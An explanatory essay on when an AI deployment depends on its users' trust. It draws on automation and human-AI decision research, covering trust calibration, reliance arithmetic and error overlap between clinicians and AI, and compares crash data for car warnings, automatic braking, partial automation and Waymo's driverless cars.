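# When an AI deployment needs its users' trust and when it does not

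## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and what is trust calibration?

Trust calibration is the effort to match people's trust in an AI system to the system's reliability. The term also refers to the match itself. The idea comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories, and it now shapes much of the research on how people take advice from AI. Calibration matters much more in some uses of AI than in others.

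When a doctor reads a chest scan and a program suggests pneumonia, the program advises and the doctor decides. This is called decision support. If she rejects a correct suggestion, the patient goes untreated, and if she follows a wrong one, the patient gets the wrong treatment, so her beliefs about the program affect the result almost directly. A machine that reads the postcode on an envelope and drops the letter into a bag is an example of autonomous operation, in which the output takes effect without a person deciding each case. Most people who post letters have never thought about the machine, and their opinion of it would not change where their letters go.

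A deployment of either kind succeeds when people use the system and that use gives good results. Either condition can fail without the other, since doctors may follow a program faithfully and diagnose worse as a result, or leave a good one switched off.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what she expects, together with a willingness to risk harm if it doesn't. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to do what people expect of it, whatever anyone believes. Reliance is acting on the system's output or letting the system act. Public policy and user research tend to focus on different concepts among these. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) note in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that the European Union's ethics guidelines set conditions for the system, while research with users looks at why people do or don't trust it.

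John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, connects trust to reliance through a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which is trust. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, but many things can prevent a user from acting on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

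Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew kept relying on it even though it was no longer trustworthy, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

People sometimes rely on an AI system without trusting it, which is perhaps the least intuitive case. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students who had compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent, and they used AI heavily despite doubting it. One student called it "terrible at math" but said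 it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight people's accounts of their own habits show that reliance without trust happens, but not how common it is.

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. For example, a writer may accept a spelling checker's "correction" to a word that was fine, or overlook a misspelling because the checker did not mark it. These terms need not imply that the person was foolish. A doctor who follows a program that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes accept an error, but following it may still have been a sensible policy.

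### Risk, contracts and warranted trust

The sense of "trust" given above doesn't specify what the person trusts the system to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives a careful answer. It starts from trust between people: one person trusts another if she believes the other will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to what the other does. It then works out what has to be true when the other party is an AI model.

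Trusting an AI system requires a perceived risk: the person must think that a bad outcome for her from its use is possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score faces such a risk, because a wrong score may leave the bank with a borrower who defaults. The applicant is an affected person, meaning that the output concerns her but she does not operate the system. Her risk is a refusal or a higher interest rate than she deserves. Someone who already knows the answer risks nothing by using the system, so whether she trusts it is not a meaningful question.

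On this definition, a person who posts a letter and gives no thought to the sorting machine or its errors does not trust the machine, even though she would mind if the letter went astray. She does not distrust it either. Jacovi and colleagues define distrust as a belief that the system may fail, combined with a refusal to be exposed to it, and she has no belief about the machine at all.

The person must also expect something in particular. Jacovi and colleagues call this expectation a contract and argue that any discussion of trust in AI must state it. In their example, a model sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks and is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. A loan officer who knows only this can't trust the model to be correct. But suppose she learns that it is right for 90% of applicants under forty and 10% of those over forty, with equal numbers of each (the figures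 are only for illustration). She can then follow the model for younger applicants and do the opposite for older ones. The model's overall accuracy is the same, but she can now anticipate when it will be right. "Trusting the model to be correct" therefore means something like knowing the pattern that separates its correct answers from its errors, rather than believing that its average score is high.

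Correctness is only one possible contract. Others might be not discriminating by race or keeping personal data private, and a person can sensibly trust a model to meet one contract while distrusting it on another. A contract also includes the circumstances in which the model is used. For example, a medical classifier may do well on samples like its training data and badly on samples with rare features.

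A person H trusts a model M with respect to a contract C when H believes that M can keep C and accepts vulnerability to what M does. M is trustworthy with respect to C when it can keep C. These definitions do not link H's belief to M's ability. Jacovi and colleagues make that link by calling trust warranted when M's trustworthiness causes it.

One way to test whether a person's trust in an AI system is warranted is to ask whether it would change if the system's trustworthiness changed. A researcher would measure trust, then make the model worse or better, or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. For example, a doctor might use a diagnostic program that has both an attractive interface and an accurate model. If she trusts it because it is accurate, she would lose trust if the accuracy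 fell. If she trusts it because of the interface, she would go on trusting it, and her trust is unwarranted even though the program is accurate.

That last verdict may be too strict. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found several competing definitions of trust at the right level. They propose that trust is appropriate when the trustworthiness a person believes a system has equals its actual trustworthiness, regardless of where the belief came from. If a website is sound, a shopper who trusts it for its polished design may have appropriate trust without warranted trust.

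The looser standard seems good enough for a system that never changes, but AI systems do change. If a supplier's update makes the diagnostic program worse on children's scans, the doctor whose trust followed its results has some chance of noticing, provided she sees how the cases turn out, while the doctor who trusted it because she liked the interface has none. Even warranted trust takes time to change. Lee and See report that operators' trust falls and recovers gradually after a fault, so a researcher who took the second measurement too soon would catch only part of the change.

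### Where calibration came from

Work on calibrating people's trust in machines goes back at least to 1987, when Bonnie Muir published a model of how users come to trust decision aids. An early experiment found a gap between trust and reliance. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

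The vocabulary most researchers still use comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They called neglect or underuse of automation "disuse" and said it was commonly caused by false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in one check in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In a million checks, the alarm will catch 99 of the 100 faults but also go off about 10,000 times when nothing is wrong, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Operators who stop responding have judged the alarm quite accurately, but they will still miss a real fault. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

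They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people around it, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. The term also shifts attention from the user to the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use and is responsible for it.

Lee and See's diagram plots a system's capability on one axis and a person's trust in it on the other. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above it is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse, so raising trust helps only people who are below the line. A crew like the Royal Majesty's is above the line and needs to trust its system less. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is therefore to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They add that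 a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one, if operators can understand it well enough to know when to use it. Jacovi and colleagues' definitions lead them to a similar conclusion, that developers should want users to distrust a system where it cannot keep a contract.

### Right on average, right case by case

A person can have exactly the right level of trust in a system and still get little from it. Suppose the doctor knows that her program, which answers yes or no to pneumonia, is right in 80 cases out of 100. If she follows it every time, she is right in 80 cases. If she follows it in 80 cases and overrules it in 20, but has no idea which answers are wrong, she will on average accept 64 correct answers and overrule 4 wrong ones, so she is right in only 68. Her judgement helps only if she can tell the program's good answers from its bad ones, and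 if she could do so perfectly, she would be right in all 100. In each case, she has the same accurate belief about the program's overall reliability.

Lee and See use "calibration" narrowly, to mean how well a person's level of trust matches the system's level of capability. They use two other terms for what this leaves out. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a system can get much better or much worse and her trust will barely change. Specificity is whether her trust depends on the particular function she is using (functional specificity) and on how the system is performing at the moment (temporal specificity).

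Some evidence suggests that people manage this. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. More surprisingly, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that when an automated system's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of general readiness to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See guess that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. The result suggests that readiness to trust and lack of discernment are different traits.

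All of this assumes that a suggestion is either right or wrong and that someone can find out which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions don't fit this assumption. They imagine a hiker at a fork in thick fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the recommendation was well placed, but the decision still turned out badly.

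Stating the contract answers part of this, since the tool met its contract about distance and had none about shelter. But the hiker would have had to know which contract he needed, and working that out was most of his problem. Benk and Sokol think calibration suits decisions where the options and goals are already clear, and that researchers have applied it well beyond those. Reading a scan for pneumonia is probably close enough to that kind of decision, but asking a chatbot whether to take a job abroad is not, or at least it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

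## When does a deployment succeed or fail by its users' trust?

User trust is essential to a deployment when four conditions hold: users can accept the output, reject it or switch the system off; a wrong choice has bad consequences; they cannot easily check the output; and they are free not to use the system. If any condition is missing, their trust matters in a narrower way or not at all. A doctor using a pneumonia program meets all four, and her opinion of it can change what happens to her patients. The public's opinion of a letter-sorting machine has almost no effect on the post, and the four conditions explain most of the difference.

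### What each condition contributes

Trust affects a result only by changing what a person does. If an emergency brake acts before the driver can react, her trust in it can't change whether the car stops in time. If she can turn the brake off beforehand, her trust matters for that one decision, and she only has to judge whether the brake does more good than harm overall. A doctor who decides whether to accept an AI's suggestion on each scan can also benefit from knowing which suggestions to doubt.

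Trust hardly matters when a wrong choice does little harm. If a music service suggests a dull song, the listener loses a minute and skips to the next one. Trust can also hardly matter in a serious task, because its importance depends on how much the outcome changes when the user accepts the AI's recommendation instead of rejecting it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe the extreme case, in which neither the person's judgement nor the AI's recommendation carries any information. Even if a patient's life depended on the answer, it would then make no difference whether the doctor followed the AI or their own judgement.

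*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports signs that participants facing higher stakes accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than those facing low stakes. Participants who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong recommendations, but they also rejected more right ones, so taking longer was not clearly associated with better judgement.

The cost of checking matters as well as the cost of a mistake. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a user who either accepts an AI recommendation or solves the problem herself. A correct decision earns her 1, a wrong one loses her β, and solving the problem costs her λ in time and effort. If she would be right with probability h on her own, she should accept whenever the recommendation's probability of being right is at least

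h − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose a user is always right when she does the work herself. She gains 1 point for a right decision, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.5 for doing the work. She should accept any recommendation from the AI system that is at least 75% likely to be right. If a wrong decision loses her 9 points, the threshold rises to 95%. If a wrong decision loses her 1 point but the work loses her only 0.02, the threshold is 99%. She will then do nearly everything herself, and her opinion of the system will barely affect the outcome.

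Solving a problem from scratch is usually the most laborious way to check an answer. A completed sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve, and a person who can check answers that easily can make good use of a program she doesn't trust at all. When checking takes a lot of work, she has to act on an estimate of how likely the system is to be right, so her trust in it matters. Bansal and colleagues assume that the system states this probability and that the user rightly believes it, which leaves out most of the problem of calibration.

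Being free not to use a system is different from being able to overrule its output. A caseworker whose employer makes her open a risk-scoring program may still be able to overrule its scores. Her employer doesn't need her trust to get her to use the program, but the quality of her decisions still depends on whether she recognises a bad score. A doctor who is free to close the program won't use it if she thinks poorly of it, so it can't help, however good it is. The freedom to refuse also matters for the people a system affects. Jacovi and colleagues qualify their discussion of a loan applicant's trust in a credit-scoring model with "if they have a choice". If an applicant has nowhere else to borrow, the bank will score her whether or not she trusts the model.

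### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting

When all four conditions hold, a short calculation shows how a person's acceptance affects the result. Suppose a doctor has to identify which of many possible diseases is causing a set of symptoms, and a program proposes one. The program is right with probability a. The doctor accepts its answer with probability r1 when it is right and r0 when it is wrong. When she rejects it, she gives the answer she would have given alone, which is right with probability h1 in the cases the program gets right and h0 in the cases it gets wrong.

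In a case the program gets right, she is right if she accepts, and if she rejects she is right with probability h1. In a case it gets wrong, accepting makes her wrong, so she has to reject the answer and also know a better one. Weighting the two kinds of case by how often they occur gives

joint accuracy = a[r1 + (1 − r1)h1] + (1 − a)(1 − r0)h0

The formula assumes that, within each kind of case, her decision to accept does not depend on whether her own answer is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a = 0.90, h1 = 0.85 and h0 = 0.60.

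| What the doctor does | r1 | r0 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Accepts 80% of its answers at random | 0.8 | 0.8 | 88.5% |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one | 1 | 0 | 96% |

More trust raises the user's accuracy up to 90%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in how often she accepts the AI's answers adds 0.75 points to her accuracy, even if she can't tell which ones are wrong. To get above 90%, she has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

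The claim that trust matters to a deployment can mean that users need enough trust to use the system, or that they need enough discernment to catch its errors. A hospital that persuades its doctors to rely on a good program may meet the first need without making the doctors any better at catching the program's errors.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model of yes-or-no decisions, in which rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. They prove that a person who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones will not, on average, do better than the system alone. They also show that different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. If a system is right 70% of the time, a person who accepts every answer scores 70%, but so does someone who accepts only 40% of the answers, if those are all right.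 The first person can improve only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the second already picks well and mainly needs to accept more. Because accuracy alone can't distinguish these two people, Schoeffer and colleagues want studies to report reliance and accuracy separately.

Discernment helps only if the person has a better answer to offer. If h0 is 0 in the example, the doctor is always wrong when the program is wrong. Perfect discrimination then gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0, or 90%, the same as accepting every answer, so calibration adds nothing. In a real clinic, knowing that an answer is wrong might still help her, because she could order another test or ask a colleague, but the formula leaves out those options. It also fits yes-or-no questions badly, because anyone who knows that "yes" is wrong knows the answer is "no".

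If the doctor is imperfect at telling right answers from wrong ones, she can score lower than someone who accepts everything. With h0 back at 0.60, rejecting all the wrong answers would raise her score by 6 points, while rejecting all the right ones would lower it by 13.5. She therefore comes out ahead only if she rejects wrong answers at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she rejects right ones. For example, if she rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, she scores 92.3%.

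That last figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. People mostly reject an answer because they have a different one in mind. Suppose the doctor rejects answers at the same rates as before, but she knows the right diagnosis whenever she rejects a wrong answer and has a mistaken one in mind whenever she rejects a right answer. Her accuracy is then 90.5%, hardly better than if she accepted everything. She now corrects every error she catches, but she also replaces every right answer she rejects with a wrong one, and there are many more right answers to reject.

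### Do people and systems err on the same cases?

The value of h0 depends on how far a person's errors overlap with the system's. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that accuracy alone doesn't reveal this overlap. Of two models that are each right 90% of the time, one may fail on the cases that clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right. In the formula, a clinician working with the first model has an h0 of 0 and can't exceed 90% accuracy. If the model failed only on cases she gets right, she could get every case right with perfect discernment.

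A language model and a tired doctor may fail on the same cases, even though they go wrong for very different reasons, because some inputs are harder and can cause very different systems to fail. Amoei and colleagues are therefore cautious about assuming little overlap. They cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than would be expected by chance.

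In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared an AI program's results with radiologists' original reports on mammograms from 454 women who had had cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. Both found 205 of the cancers, the program alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. The radiologists had found 76% of the cancers the program found, but only 21% of those it missed. Combining the two so that every cancer found by either was caught would have detected 68% of the cancers, compared with about 81% if their misses had been unrelated.

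The program and the radiologists overlapped much less on false alarms. The program flagged 28 of 454 women whose cancer had not come back, and the radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as negative. A radiologist would therefore be a good check on this program's false alarms but a poor one on its misses, and a single figure for overlap would hide that difference. AI and human readers may also differ somewhat in which cancers they miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed.

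People's errors can also be nearly unrelated to a model's, which lets people improve on the model's answers if they can tell when it is wrong. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The experts were right about 43% of the pitches that the models got right and 39% of those the models got wrong. At least one side was right on 78% of the pitches, compared with 63% for the models alone. But when only one side was right, it was the models 32 times and the experts 13 times, so someone who couldn't tell which to believe should have followed the models every time.

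Forecasting results vary greatly between tasks. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with forecasts from GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 (1 is perfect correlation) on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, but 0.22 for the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Adding the AI's forecasts to well-adjusted human ones left the average squared error on ForecastBench at 0.154. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and −0.34 on the survey experiments. This was the only prompt tested that made a correlation negative.

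Byun and Wilder also explain why shared errors matter more to a person who is unsure how good the system is. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, and when the AI's errors tend to match her own, she can be sure of benefiting only if the AI is good enough, and her own judgement poor enough, to outweigh the overlap. Most users of a new model probably lack that knowledge, at least at first.

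In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove that, in their model, once a person's and an AI's errors are correlated beyond a threshold, no rule for combining their answers by stated confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for the threshold holds only when both the person and the AI do little better than chance, so it is not much use for a program that is right 90% of the time. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

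### How well people tell right from wrong

Shared errors can't fully explain that poor average, because people often fail to use the better answers they have. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the first diagnoses and the AI's advice in only three studies.

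In one study, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, the AI was right 80% of the time, and the final decisions were right 77% of the time. Either the radiologist's first diagnosis or the AI's was correct on about 95% of the readings, so choosing correctly between them could have greatly improved the results. But when the radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, and they would have done better by always accepting its advice.

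Campagner and colleagues show that when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians keep any answer they share with it, the combination beats the AI if and only if clinicians overrule it correctly more often than wrongly. In all four studies where the combination fell short, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and their overruling did more harm than good. All four used simulated AI advice, whose errors may have been harder or easier to spot than those of a real AI.

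The endoscopists in another of the studies did much better. They diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips with a real AI tool that was right 73% of the time. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with the tool, and would have reached 87% if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the tool had it. They overruled the tool correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. The independence assumption fails here, because when the tool was wrong, the endoscopists ended up with its answer in 36% of the cases they had first got right and 82% of the cases they had first got wrong. Part of that gap is automatic, because with only two possible answers, an endoscopist who was also wrong had already given the same answer as the tool.

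Signal detection theory, which studies how people tell signal from noise, can separate discernment from a general readiness to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of errors a person corrects and F the share of true statements she wrongly changes, and let z convert each share to a position on the normal curve. Her sensitivity, which measures discernment, is z(H) − z(F). Her criterion, which is higher the more readily she accepts statements, is −½[z(H) + z(F)].

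A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 10% of true statements has the same sensitivity, about 1.53, as a colleague who corrects 85% and wrongly changes 31%. The colleague is more suspicious but no better at telling errors from true statements. Under the original assumptions, if they rejected the diagnostic program's wrong and right answers at these rates, the first reviewer would score about 92% and the colleague about 91%.

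How suspicious a user should be of a program's answers depends on how often they are wrong and on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. Suppose nine answers in ten are right. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the user should reject an answer only when the evidence she has is more than nine times as likely to arise from a wrong answer as from a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, she should reject whenever the evidence points towards an error at all. Two hospitals with equally discerning doctors could therefore use the same program and rightly want different levels of trust in it.

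In some tasks, people who trust an AI more may be worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which one task was to identify sources of carbohydrates with AI advice. Participants who expressed more trust accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, but trust did not correlate significantly with accepting its right ones.

Designers can help users tell when to trust a system by making its errors more predictable. Bansal and colleagues retrained models to do well where users would accept their answers, even if that lowered overall accuracy. On data for predicting deaths in hospital, one retrained model lost 0.4 points of accuracy, and the value they expected users to get from it rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the value calculated from its actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The idea seems sound to me in principle,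 but this is weak evidence that the method works.

Discernment adds less to trust as systems improve. Suppose the diagnostic program becomes right 99% of the time while h1 and h0 stay the same. Accepting every answer now gives 99% accuracy, and perfect discernment gives 99.6%. To do better than accepting everything, the doctor would have to reject wrong answers at more than about 25 times the rate at which she rejects right ones, so occasionally overruling the program on instinct would probably make her results worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of people who overlook how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. When the overlap is moderate, weak AI advice makes these people do worse than they would alone, and very strong AI does better alone than with them. In a million cases, the last 0.6 points amount to 6,000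 diagnoses. Whether that justifies keeping a doctor in the decision depends on the number of patients and the harm each error does.

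## What happens when no person stands between the system and the result?

If nobody can accept or reject a system's answers, the result is right exactly as often as the system is. That is an improvement only if the system is right more often than the person it replaces, and someone has to find out whether it is before the system is deployed.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, name three systems that work without human intervention and need no explanation: ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They say a system can go without explanation either because a bad result has no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust its decisions, even if it isn't perfect.

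The first reason covers a badly chosen advert, but only the second can cover collision avoidance, where an error could kill hundreds of people. The example isn't an exact fit, because on most airliners the equipment chooses whether to climb or descend but a pilot flies the manoeuvre. The second reason still involves trust, but from engineers and regulators who judge the whole system by its record, rather than from a user who judges one answer at a time.

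Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations are needed when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that the designers couldn't write down everything they wanted from the system. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about. Their example of incompleteness is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Such a system could meet its target in every test and still fail patients, because the tests wouldn't check whether patients stick to the treatment. An explanation gives someone a chance to notice what the designers left out.

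In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) accept the general reasoning but object that the three examples leave out who would receive the explanation. Someone posting a letter may not care how the sorting machine works, but an engineer may need an explanation to debug it. An aviation company likewise needs to understand its collision avoidance system, even if passengers rarely ask about it. This seems right, but the engineer's need differs from that of a doctor using a diagnostic program. The doctor has to decide about the patient in front of her, while the engineer can study a batch of failures afterwards and change the machine. Those changes can make the system more trustworthy without increasing its users' trust in it.

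### Warnings and automatic brakes

Car safety offers the best natural comparison between systems that advise a person and systems that act. A forward collision warning flashes, beeps or shakes the seat when the car is about to hit the one in front. It prevents a crash only if the driver notices it, takes it seriously and brakes in time. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the driver doesn't.

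Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, used police reports from 22 American states for 2010–2014 to compare how often cars with and without these optional systems ran into the back of another vehicle. She compared cars of the same model and measured crashes per year of insurance cover. Warnings alone cut these crashes by 27%, and warnings with automatic braking cut them by 50%. For crashes with injuries, the cuts were 20% and 56%.

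Of every 100 crashes without either system, a warning would prevent 27, and adding automatic braking would prevent another 23. Two later sets of results show a wider gap. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) repeated the comparison within one manufacturer's cars, and a U.S. Department of Transportation summary gives results from data that several carmakers pooled.

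| Data | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Several makes, 2010–2014 (Cicchino) | 27% | 50% |
| General Motors, 2013–2015 models (Cicchino) | 17% | 43% |
| Carmakers' pooled data (U.S. Department of Transportation) | 16% | 49% |

Comparing cars of the same model removes many differences in size, weight and design, and Cicchino also adjusted for the driver's age, sex and insurance risk and for where the owner kept the car. But nobody assigned the systems at random. People who pay extra for automatic braking may drive more carefully than people who don't, or may feel freer to look away from the road. The first study's two figures also came from partly different makes. For example, Fiat Chrysler cars counted only towards the figure for warnings alone, and Subarus only towards the figure for warnings with braking.

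Nearly all the cars with optional systems also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American research body where Cicchino works, acknowledges in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) that this may account for some of the benefit. The General Motors cars with automatic braking also had better sensors. They could detect a vehicle about 110 metres ahead, compared with 60 metres for the cars that only gave warnings, and their systems also worked at very low speeds. Some of the gap between 17% and 43% must come from detecting more hazards, but the study can't show how much.

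One system in the 2017 study left the driver out almost entirely. Some Volvos came standard with an automatic brake that worked at up to 19 mph and gave no warning first, and these cars had 43% fewer rear-end crashes. Most of them lacked adaptive cruise control, and no buyer had chosen the brake as an extra, so two of the earlier doubts largely disappear. But Cicchino had to compare the Volvos with other makers' luxury cars, and Volvo buyers may be unusual in other ways. The studies agree fairly well despite their different weaknesses, so much of the gain probably comes from braking without waiting for the driver.

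The whole gain can't be attributed to drivers' distrust, because a driver may believe every warning and still react half a second too late. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, notes that many drivers in lane departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and trust calibration would not help them. Automatic braking removes the effects of slowness, distraction and disbelief together, and crash records can't separate them. It also has a drawback that warnings lack. In the 2017 study, cars with warnings and automatic braking were 20% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped more sharply than the drivers following them expected.

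### Supervised and driverless cars

Partial automation does more of the driving than an emergency brake, because it continuously steers and controls following distance. But it also depends more on the driver, who has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. If automating more of the driving always made it safer, cars with partial automation should crash less than cars with only emergency braking.

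There is little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Cicchino compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with and without it. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with warnings and automatic braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with neither, and Rogues that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the extra reduction, because the apparent gain was the same on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation, as on the fast roads it was designed for. Cicchino suspected the headlights, because Rogues with partial automation more often had good ones and the differences were largest in the dark. In the BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane departure crashes.

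These cars were five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better. The records also don't show whether a driver had the automation switched on when she crashed, which could hide a modest benefit. But the design has an obvious weakness, because it leaves the driver with the dull job of watching a system in which she rarely has to intervene. Overtrust can still kill her, and Mueller reports that regular users often have a false sense of security about what these systems can do.

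Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to supervise them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared them with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, only 22% met or possibly met this standard.

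Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower. Waymo did much of its driving in Phoenix, where people crash more often than in the other three cities, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the 68% to about 67%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that result is based on two crashes.

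The comparison has several flaws, and they don't all favour Waymo. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that people fail to report about a third of injury crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests that the cars drove on slower streets, which would favour Waymo, though nobody has published the mileage needed to check. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways for both groups.

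Empty cars also distort the injury figure, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the crashes of occupied cars did, the 81% would fall to roughly 74%. This rough correction suggests that empty seats explain a small part of the difference. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California still carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

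None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes. More driving will allow a better comparison. By Waymo's own count, its cars had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had.

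The difference between the 68% and the poor results for partial automation can't all be credited to removing the driver, because the studies used different comparison groups. Cicchino compared cars with partial automation with similar cars that already had emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with everything people drive in those cities, including old cars without emergency braking and cars with drunk drivers. Waymo also uses remote staff to assist its cars, so people are still involved. The result is also about Waymo rather than driverless cars in general. Its former rival Cruise had 41 comparable driverless crashes in the same data but never published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

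Waymo's record complicates Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition. City driving is incompletely specified by their standard, since nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail. But crashes can be counted whatever their cause, and enough miles can show a low crash rate without anyone explaining the car's driving decisions. The condition still matters for harms that nobody counts, such as a car regularly blocking ambulances without hitting them.

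### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

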